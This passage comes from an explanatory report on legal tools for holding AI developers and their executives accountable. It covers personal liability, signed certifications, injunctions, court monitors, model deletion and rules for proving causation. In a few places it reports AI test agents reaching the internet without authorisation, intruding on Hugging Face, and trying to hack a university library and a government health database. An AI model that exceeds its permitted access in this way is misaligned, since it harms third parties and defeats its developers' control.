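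The lawsuit against Meta's directors shows how insurance can absorb a personal penalty. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee legal compliance. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors set up no oversight system or knowingly ignore warnings. Meta's shareholders sued after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and Meta paid a $5 billion fine over privacy violations. Their suit was the first of this kind to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

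Meta shareholders sought $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers. The parties settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, for $190 million, about 2.4% of that sum. Directors' and officers' insurance paid the settlement, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct and whistleblower protection.

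The shareholders also alleged that the board agreed to the $5 billion fine partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). If true, this would suggest executives fear personal sanctions far more than company fines, but the case settled before the court could rule on the allegation.

Oversight suits do little to deter hidden harms. Shareholders bring them to recover the company's losses, and a company that nobody catches has paid no fines or damages to recover.

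An executive can't pass a prison sentence or a ban from running companies on to an insurer. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but typically only after a final court ruling, so defendants can keep their cover by settling. A legislature can close part of this gap. In Britain, financial firms are barred from paying fines that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on their employees, or insuring employees against them.

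### Rats in a warehouse

In some industries, American courts can convict an executive who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. The leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned John Park, the president of a national grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses in 1970 and in another in 1971. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him of a minor crime, and his fine was $250.

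The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Lawyers call this basis for liability the *responsible corporate officer* rule. Park could have defended himself by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation. Penalties under the rule can be much heavier than his. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months in prison each, after salmonella in its eggs had made thousands of people ill. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

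The rule applies mainly to food, drugs and pollution, where legislatures have created crimes that don't require proof that the defendant knew of the violation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose only civil fines on developers, so an executive can't go to prison under either law. A similar rule for AI would stop executives from avoiding liability by not knowing what their company did. It would be harsh if it covered every harm, because food companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, but AI developers can't yet guarantee that a model will never misbehave. A narrower offence, such as failing to keep logs or report incidents, would punish executives for things they can control.

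### An order that follows one person

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection regulator, can issue orders that bind named individuals. In 2020 hackers stole the data of about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. According to the FTC, Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security weaknesses for two years while the company publicly claimed to protect customer data properly.

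The final order of January 2023 requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company that collects data from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. These duties last ten years, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Uber, which had bought Drizly in 2021, closed it in 2024, but the order still binds Rellas. The FTC wanted the order to keep binding him after he left Drizly because executives often move from company to company.

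The order is a mild sanction, because Rellas paid no fine and can still run a company. It also came only after people had noticed a breach. But he can't use an indemnity or insurance to avoid the duties it imposes. A similar order could require an AI executive to keep logs and report incidents at any developer they later join.

One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming Rellas. CyberScoop quotes her as saying that most chief executives of large companies have "little to no involvement" in the practices the FTC investigates. Her objection has some force for companies with thousands of products, but less for an AI developer whose chief executive decides when to release its main model.

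### Hiding a breach at Uber

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, is one of the few executives convicted for hiding a data breach. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC about an earlier breach at Uber. Ten days later he learned that hackers had used the same weakness again and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*, Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". He arranged a payment of $100,000 to the hackers in return for contracts that falsely stated they had taken no data.

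The plan worked for a year, until Uber's new management discovered the truth and disclosed the breach in November 2017. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan's appeals ended in June 2026, almost ten years after the breach, when the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

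Prosecuting concealment is valuable when harms are hard to detect, because hiding a harm directly lowers the chance of being penalized for it. Uber's silence also harmed others. After their deal with Uber, the same hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it.

But Sullivan's crime depended on an open government investigation. A developer that finds an intrusion in its logs doesn't commit that crime by staying silent if no authority has asked and no law requires a report. The White House's order to disclose incidents may have changed this for the leading AI developers, since an executive who knowingly gave a false answer could be prosecuted for lying to the government.

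Dozens of security chiefs argued that Sullivan was a scapegoat. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reported that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, learned of the breach within about six hours. The judge called Kalanick "at least as culpable" and asked why prosecutors hadn't charged him, but the prosecutor declined to answer.

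Some security chiefs also told the judge that they were afraid to do their jobs. Sullivan's lawyer said the case had already pushed the industry towards disclosure, which, if true, would be evidence of general deterrence. But the lawyer had a reason to say this, because a judge who thinks others have already been deterred has less reason to impose a prison sentence.

### Does punishing individuals work?

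There is little good evidence on whether punishing individuals makes companies more careful. Shimshack describes a 2005 study by Miller of repeat pollution offences by American companies between 1970 and 1997. Criminal enforcement seemed to reduce them more than civil or administrative penalties did, but Shimshack calls the results "extremely preliminary". The study also measured offending by companies, so it doesn't separate the effect of jailing a manager from that of giving the company a criminal record. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, a later review by Gray and Shimshack found that facilities under the main air and water laws generally responded about equally to inspections, civil enforcement and criminal enforcement.

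Prison for environmental crime is also rare. According to the same article, the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections in 2011 and completed 3,241 civil cases and 250 criminal ones. Convicted managers received a combined 89 years in prison, or about four months per criminal case. Most managers know that a prison sentence is unlikely, so these figures don't measure the effect of a more credible threat.

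Britain has tried a broader approach in banking. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent violations in the areas it covers. After a botched computer upgrade in 2018 locked many customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts, regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

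The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, surveyed firms about these rules in 2020, and a large majority said that individuals were behaving better. But the firms were answering their own regulator. The rules also took effect at all British banks at the same time, so there were no similar banks to compare them with.

### Lawsuits and bills aimed at AI executives

People who sue over ChatGPT now often name Altman as well as OpenAI. The parents of the 16-year-old in California did so in August 2025. In September 2026, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman. They allege that executives put the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but had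 not alerted the police.

Under ordinary American accident law, executives are liable for their company's wrongs only if they directed them or took part in them, which is why these complaints so often use the word "personally". Fortune (2025) reported that a suit over a killing in Connecticut alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections". The suit also names 20 unidentified employees and investors. The Florida Attorney General's 2026 complaint alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

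Adding Altman as a defendant probably won't increase what victims receive, because OpenAI has far more money than most defendants. It may still affect behaviour, since an executive who is sued must spend time on the case and may have to explain particular decisions under oath.

Several recent proposals would add criminal penalties. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). If such penalties reach only the company, they may deter little better than civil fines. A company can't go to prison, although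 criminal procedure has some advantages for enforcement, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The penalty for continuing to develop it would be a 20-year prison sentence (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*). Because the crime would be building the system, prosecutors wouldn't have to link it to any harm, but they would have to find out about the project and prove that the system met the legal definition.

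### Who knew what

Responsibility in an AI company is often divided among people who each know only some of the facts. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage knew less about the agents' message board than some of their staff did. If the law punished only people who knew of the danger, those leaders would probably escape punishment. It would most likely punish the on-call staff, who had investigated the message board but had little power over the testing programme.

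In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk should face personal consequences. Such a rule is fair to executives who make honest mistakes, but it rewards those who avoid learning about problems. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors must show that the executive strongly suspected the truth and took active steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who simply never paid for a search of the company's logs would be hard to convict.

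A rule based on reasonable care would work better here, because it could treat the failure to search as the offence. Choosing whom to blame would still be a problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that members of a team may expect to escape punishment because nobody can establish who was responsible. A company can also shift the blame to someone junior. In the Volkswagen emissions case, an American court sentenced a compliance manager to seven years in prison, while the former chief executive stayed in Germany, beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

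### Signed safety certifications

A legislature could require a named executive to sign a safety certification before a developer releases a model or runs a dangerous test, so that it is clear in advance who is responsible. The closest American precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds. The Act requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its financial reports, and an executive who wilfully makes a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

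A signature doesn't prove that the signer knew a statement was false. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

An AI certification would need to cover facts that the executive can check, because a statement such as "this model is safe" is too vague to enforce. For example, an executive could certify that staff had searched the logs of recent tests, that an attached list included every unauthorised action they found, and that particular safeguards were running. If an executive had been required to sign such a certification before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, they would have had a strong reason to ask other teams what they had seen, and might have learned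 of the unauthorised internet access in May.

Certification also lets a regulator punish a false statement before anyone is harmed. Suppose the law requires the $2 million monitoring system, and the chief executive in the earlier example must certify each year that it is running. If auditors expose a false certificate one time in four, a punishment equivalent to $750,000 would offset the $187,500 a year that the chief executive would gain by skipping the system. Without certification, the punishment had to be equivalent to $75 million. The reduction depends on auditors being able to inspect the developer's systems, because false certificates would otherwise rarely be exposed.

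## Court and regulator orders that stop or change development

To win damages, a victim must trace an injury to its source. A court or regulator can avoid that problem by acting before anyone is hurt and ordering a developer to add a safeguard, withdraw a product or stop training a model. The order depends on evidence of what the developer is doing, and it binds even a company that could not pay for the harm.

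### Acting before the harm

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), Shavell compares preventing a dangerous act, punishing the act once someone commits it, and punishing any harm that results. Punishing only harm is easiest for the authorities, because they don't have to judge in advance which acts are dangerous. But it deters poorly when injurers can't pay or are likely to escape punishment. A much smaller penalty can deter if it applies to the act itself, as in the earlier example of the substandard chemical tank.

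A court can use an injunction to prevent an act and to punish a company that does it anyway. Disobeying the injunction is contempt of court, and the judge can fine the company for every day it fails to comply or jail the executives responsible.

In the running example, the developer has a 5% chance of paying, so an award has to reach $800 million before strict liability makes the $2 million monitoring system worth buying. Suppose a court instead orders the developer to install the system, and an inspector has a 50% chance each year of noticing if it doesn't. A fine above $4 million is then enough to make complying the less expensive choice, and a developer with $50 million in assets can pay that.

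A court can order a company to stop without anyone having traced an injury to it, but someone outside the company must still know about the conduct, persuade a judge that it is dangerous enough to stop, and check afterwards that the company has complied. Before July 2026, Hugging Face could not have asked a court to stop OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, because it had no way of knowing that the agents in them were reaching the internet.

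### What a plaintiff has to show

The usual American test comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute over online sales. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show that:

- it has suffered an injury that can't be repaired
- money would not be adequate compensation
- an order is justified after weighing the hardship to each side
- an order would not harm the public interest

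Diffuse harms are hard to prove irreparable. A judge may decide that money can repair a $20 overcharge on a loan, even though hardly any of the five million borrowers affected will ever claim a refund. No payment can make up for mass deaths, but a plaintiff must also show that they are likely enough. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, to justify a preliminary injunction, which is an order that applies until trial. Few people would call a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe likely, even though its expected cost is $10 billion.

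Past victims can also fail to get an injunction. Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he lost consciousness. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face could face the same objection in federal court if it sought an order against future tests.

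Governments can often get injunctions more easily than private plaintiffs. When a state enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, many courts presume that breaking the law causes irreparable harm. State courts also apply their own tests, which can be easier to meet than the federal one.

### California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a court can issue an order against anyone who engages or "proposes to engage" in one. Private plaintiffs can win only injunctions and the return of money or property, not damages, so they don't have to prove how much harm a practice caused. A breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice, even if that law gives private people no right to sue.

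A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. Judges can refuse an injunction if the violation is over and unlikely to happen again.

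### The suit to stop five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used this law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The request covers both developing and deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

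Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two involve trying to build AI that improves itself or AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three involve releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community.

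The plaintiffs' evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face intrusion and adds incidents in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library and entered an Australian government health database. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That admission supports the plaintiffs' case for an injunction, because damages are a poor substitute if nobody could pay them.

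Executives' general warnings are weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Using these warnings in court could also discourage executives from giving them, much as punitive damages can discourage a developer from recording the dangers it finds.

The companies had not filed a defence by the day after the suit, and no court had ruled. They will probably argue that the nonprofits have lost no money or property, and that no statute forbids building a superhuman AI. Computer-crime laws forbid hacking, but they generally apply only to people who acted knowingly, and the companies can reply that they did not intend the intrusions. They can also point out that California's legislature considered the most capable models when it passed SB 53 and chose to require safety plans and incident reports. California judges sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy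 questions that they think belong to legislators or regulators.

*People v. ConAgra* (2017), a Californian case about lead paint, gives the plaintiffs some support on public nuisance. A state appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, without proof of whose paint was in which house. Promoting the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous was enough to make them liable. However, ten cities and counties brought that case, whereas a private plaintiff in a public nuisance case normally has to show an injury different from the public's. The danger of lead paint was also well established, and the remedy was clear. A judge who accepted the nonprofits' argument would have to decide how safe a future model must be, and there is no agreed way to measure that. An order to contain agents during tests would be easier to justify and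 enforce than a freeze on all development.

### Florida's request to restrain OpenAI

Florida requested a less sweeping order on September 28, 2026, when it asked a court, as part of its existing lawsuit, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, and restrict its human-like manner, including its use of the first person. The request was still pending in mid-November.

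*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Soon afterwards, Florida's lawyers argued that the company's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that rules should apply to the whole industry.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in that position, but the argument is sound. Suppose each of five developers would gain $100 million from a six-month pause if all five paused, but would lose $500 million if it paused alone. None would stop by itself, and an order against one would cost that company $500 million while its rivals carried on. An order against all five would leave each better off. The companies could try to agree among themselves to pause, but that is legally much riskier than stopping under a court order. Law360's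 *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, over harm to teenagers, may have encouraged the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. Many of the states' claims repeat the ones Meta had just settled. A success against one company can therefore make orders against others more likely, because it gives other authorities a case to copy.

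### Monitors inside the company

A judge who orders a company to change can appoint an independent monitor to check that it does. The monitor interviews staff, inspects records and reports to the court, usually at the company's expense.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for AI companies that would allow a court to suspend a company's business in Florida, according to FOX 35 Orlando. Companies whose AI systems took part in a crime could also face fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The proposal would apply to any company with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Uthmeier did not publish the full text, and planned to seek a law in the session that begins in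 March 2027.

Under this plan, a monitor would start work only after prosecutors had connected a crime to a particular company's system, so the plan would not help with a cloned voice that nobody can trace. The monitor could then find harms unrelated to the original crime, if the court allowed a wide enough search.

A monitor's value depends on what it can detect and what it costs. If a court's monitor has a 90% chance of noticing that the developer in the running example has switched off its $2 million safety system, a fine of about $2.2 million is enough to keep the system on. If the monitor charges $1 million a year, the total cost is $3 million, which is less than the $5 million of harm prevented. If it charges $4 million a year, the arrangement costs more than it saves, unless the monitor also finds other problems.

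Companies may resist court-appointed monitors. In 2013 a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple's compliance with competition law, after finding that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to his first bill, of $138,432 for two weeks, and to his requests to interview senior executives. A monitor at an AI company would need more access than Bromwich did, including to unreleased models and test logs, and few people outside the leading developers have the skills to interpret them.

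### How Facebook broke its order

The FTC's order against Facebook is an example of an order with poor checking. The FTC finalised it in August 2012 because Facebook had deceived users about privacy. Facebook paid no fine, but it had to stop misleading users, get their consent before overriding their privacy settings, and hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

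The order exposed Facebook to fines, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception but can fine it for breaking an order. According to the FTC, Facebook broke this one within four months by removing a notice that warned users their friends' apps could collect their data, even though apps were still collecting it. Cambridge Analytica later obtained its data through one such app, a personality quiz.

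The accounting firm PwC, Facebook's assessor, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, more than six years after the first alleged breach. Its share price had risen when newspapers reported the expected amount, so investors had probably feared worse.

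The new order created a privacy committee of independent directors and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally. It also barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said. Those changes address the weakness of the first order, but in 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had broken the new one too. Meta disputed the allegation.

Other companies' behaviour gives little sign that such orders deter by themselves. Google came under a similar FTC order in 2011 and paid $22.5 million in August 2012 to settle a charge of violating it. The FTC announced that penalty one day before it finalised Facebook's order, so Facebook knew what a breach might cost, and the sum was trivial for a company of its size. Twitter, also under an order since 2011, paid $150 million in 2022 because it had used phone numbers supplied for security to target advertising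 between 2013 and 2019. These cases suggest that an order is easy to ignore when checks are rare and the expected penalty is small. They are not evidence about companies that obeyed, or about how a $5 billion penalty affected firms that had not yet broken an order.

### Deleting a model

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built with data they had no right to use. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica required the firm to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it. The firm was already bankrupt, so a fine would have had little effect.

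In 2021 the FTC applied the same remedy to Everalbum, a photo storage app company. Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly telling them, and kept photos after people closed their accounts. It had to delete the models it had trained on those pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data its diet app had collected from children without parental consent.

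Deleting a model takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, and the regulator doesn't have to put a price on anyone's loss of privacy. But the penalty depends on the value of the model, which may have little to do with the harm. If a developer spent $1 billion training a model and 0.1% of the training data was unlawful, deletion would cost it $1 billion, even if retraining without that data would produce almost the same product. Unlike a fine, deletion also destroys something other people may find useful.

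These cases show that American companies will accept deletion in a settlement. They are poor evidence of general deterrence, because the companies were small or the models were a minor part of their business, and the FTC has not forced a leading AI developer to delete its main model. The remedy also depends on records, because a violation is hard to prove if the developer didn't track which data went into which model. A regulator would also struggle to confirm that the developer had deleted every copy of the model and every model derived from it.

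### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy provides the clearest case of a regulator stopping a leading AI product. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

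The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had explained more fully how it used data, given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. No court had found that anyone had suffered a loss. A lawsuit for damages would have taken years to produce the same changes, if it produced them at all.

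OpenAI's changes were modest. A child could still lie about being 18, and the company did not have to retrain its models. The later fine was less effective than the suspension. The authority announced the €15 million fine in December 2024, but OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome put it on hold in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had made its changes long before the appeal was decided.

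The suspension has a mixed record as a deterrent to other companies. Eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, the same authority had restricted the companion chatbot Replika, partly because Replika didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had not added an age check in response. In January 2025 the authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had answered questions about its data use by saying that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. A company that cares little about a market, or has no staff or assets there, has little reason to obey that country's regulator.

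### The cost of stopping useful work

A mistaken order also does harm. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's suspension to measure part of this harm. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Some Italians got around the block with tools that disguised their location. A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. This evidence doesn't show a large lasting loss, but it covers only four weeks and one kind of work, at a time when far fewer people relied on AI than in 2026.

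Posner proposed a formula for weighing mistakes in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff is right, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $300 million, and continued work would cause $1 billion of harm if the plaintiff is right. The pause is justified if P, the probability that the plaintiff is right, is above 23%. If the pause would also cost customers $700 million, a judge who counts their losses should require P to be above 50%. For a harm of $1 trillion, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Two experts who put P at 1% and 10% would then both favour the pause, but a judge following *Winter* might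 still refuse it because neither expert thinks the harm is likely.

The formula also favours narrow and temporary orders where they are enough. Suppose that cutting a developer's test agents off from the internet would cost the developer $10 million and prevent nearly all of a $1 billion harm. The threshold for ordering this is about 1%. The court can lift such an order if the danger proves imaginary, whereas deleting a model is permanent. A broad freeze may also drive customers to developers abroad whom the court can't reach, which would move some of the risk there too.

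In California, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, from which the defendant can recover losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits would struggle to post a bond that covered the lost revenue of five of the world's largest AI developers. Governments are usually exempt from posting a bond, so when a state stops a model by mistake, the developer and its customers bear the losses.

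## Proving which AI system caused a harm

An injunction does not compensate people an AI system has already hurt. To win damages, a victim may have to prove that an AI system caused the harm and show whose model it was. If a developer, a deployer (the company that offers the model to the public in a product) and a user all contributed, the court must also decide how much each pays. The legal rules on these questions affect which developers have a reason to be careful.

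### Did an AI system cause the harm?

In an ordinary American civil case, the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The victim recovers the whole loss if the probability that the defendant caused it is 60%, and nothing if it is 40%.

Suppose a health chatbot recommends a supplement that can damage the liver. Sixty of its users would have developed the same liver disease anyway, and the chatbot causes another n cases. Doctors can't tell the two groups apart. The chance that the chatbot caused any one patient's illness is therefore n/(60 + n).

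Suppose each illness costs $1 million. If n is 40, there is a 40% chance that the chatbot caused any given patient's illness, and the developer pays nothing for $40 million of harm. If n is 90, the chance is 60%, and the developer pays $150 million for $90 million of harm. Liability begins just above n = 60, so a developer whose chatbot causes 59 illnesses has no financial reason to prevent any of them. If the chatbot causes 61, the developer owes $121 million and would spend nearly that much to prevent one illness, because it would then owe nothing.

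Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, analysed an alternative called *proportional liability*, under which each victim receives the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. The developer then pays

(60 + n) × $1 million × n/(60 + n) = n × $1 million,

which is exactly the harm it caused. Preventing one illness saves it $1 million, whatever n is.

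Proportional liability works less well as compensation. It pays the sixty patients whom the chatbot never hurt and underpays the rest. It also lets people sue when there is only a 5% chance that the defendant harmed them, which could fill the courts with small claims that need expensive experts. American courts have mostly kept the ordinary rule, although many states let a patient recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor's carelessness delayed treatment.

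Someone also has to estimate n, which is hard without a baseline. Health authorities may know how common a liver disease was before a chatbot appeared, but most AI harms have no such baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how often it happens or how much damage it does.

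### Three developers and a hundred thefts

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI coding assistant wrote a piece of faulty software, but three developers' assistants could have written it. Flaws of this kind lead to 100 thefts a year, costing $1 million each. Developer A has 50% of the market and causes 20 of the thefts. B has 30% and also causes 20. C has 20% but causes 60, because its assistant is more error-prone. No victim can tell which assistant was responsible, though experts can estimate how many thefts each developer caused.

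The table shows what each developer pays in a year and how much it would save by halving the thefts it causes. Halving them would prevent $10 million of harm if A or B did it, and $30 million if C did.

| Rule | Payments by A / B / C ($ million) | Savings for A / B / C from halving its own thefts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tracing | 20 / 20 / 60 | 10 / 10 / 30 |
| More likely than not | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
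| Proportional liability | 20 / 20 / 60 | 10 / 10 / 30 |
| Market-share liability | 50 / 30 / 20 | 5 / 3 / 6 |
| Joint and several liability, if only A can pay | 100 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, C pays for every theft because it is 60% likely to be the culprit in each case. A and B pay nothing, however careless they are, as long as C stays worse. If C halves its thefts to 30 out of 70, its probability falls to 43% and no victim recovers anything. C might avoid liability even at 60%, because some American courts refuse to find a defendant liable on statistics alone.

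*Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect the full loss from any one of the wrongdoers. It normally applies when several of them contributed to the same injury, but courts have sometimes extended it to cases where only one did. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he couldn't tell who had fired it. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't.

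This rule protects victims best when some defendants have no money. If only A can pay, every victim is compensated, and A has the right incentive to prevent its own thefts. But B and C have no incentive to prevent theirs, and A pays $80 million for its rivals' mistakes, which might persuade it to withdraw the safest product on the market. If B and C can pay, A can usually make them contribute, and the incentives depend on how the court splits the bill. A split by causal share gives the same result as proportional liability, while an equal split lets each developer keep only a third of the benefit of being safer.

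Britain has switched between these rules. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos each owed damages only in proportion to the risk they had created. Victims would have lost the shares owed by insolvent employers, so within three months Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue.

### Why market share fits AI models poorly

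Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had supplied her mother. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the drug her mother took.

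The companies had all used the same formula, so a company with 10% of sales had probably caused about 10% of the injuries. Market-share liability also gives a company the right incentive when it decides how much to sell, because doubling its sales doubles the damages it owes.

Dividing liability by market share doesn't give a company enough reason to make each unit safer, because a developer that prevents a theft saves only its own market share of the loss. Developer A, with half the market, keeps half the benefit of its improvements. Developer C keeps only a fifth, although its assistant causes 7.5 times as many thefts as A's for the same amount of use. A would still keep only half if the three assistants had started out equally risky.

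New York's highest court gave a similar reason for refusing to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Guns are not identical, and their makers' sales practices don't all create the same risk. AI models probably differ more, since one developer may offer several at once and change them every few months. It is also unclear how a court would measure market share. Counting users, words generated or lines of code would give different results, and models that anyone can download free have no sales to count.

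A court could instead give the three assistants the same thousand programming tasks, count the flaws, and multiply each assistant's flaw rate by how much people use it. That would turn market-share liability into proportional liability and give developers much better incentives. The method would work only if the developers had kept copies of the versions in use when the flaws were written.

### When jurors blame the AI system

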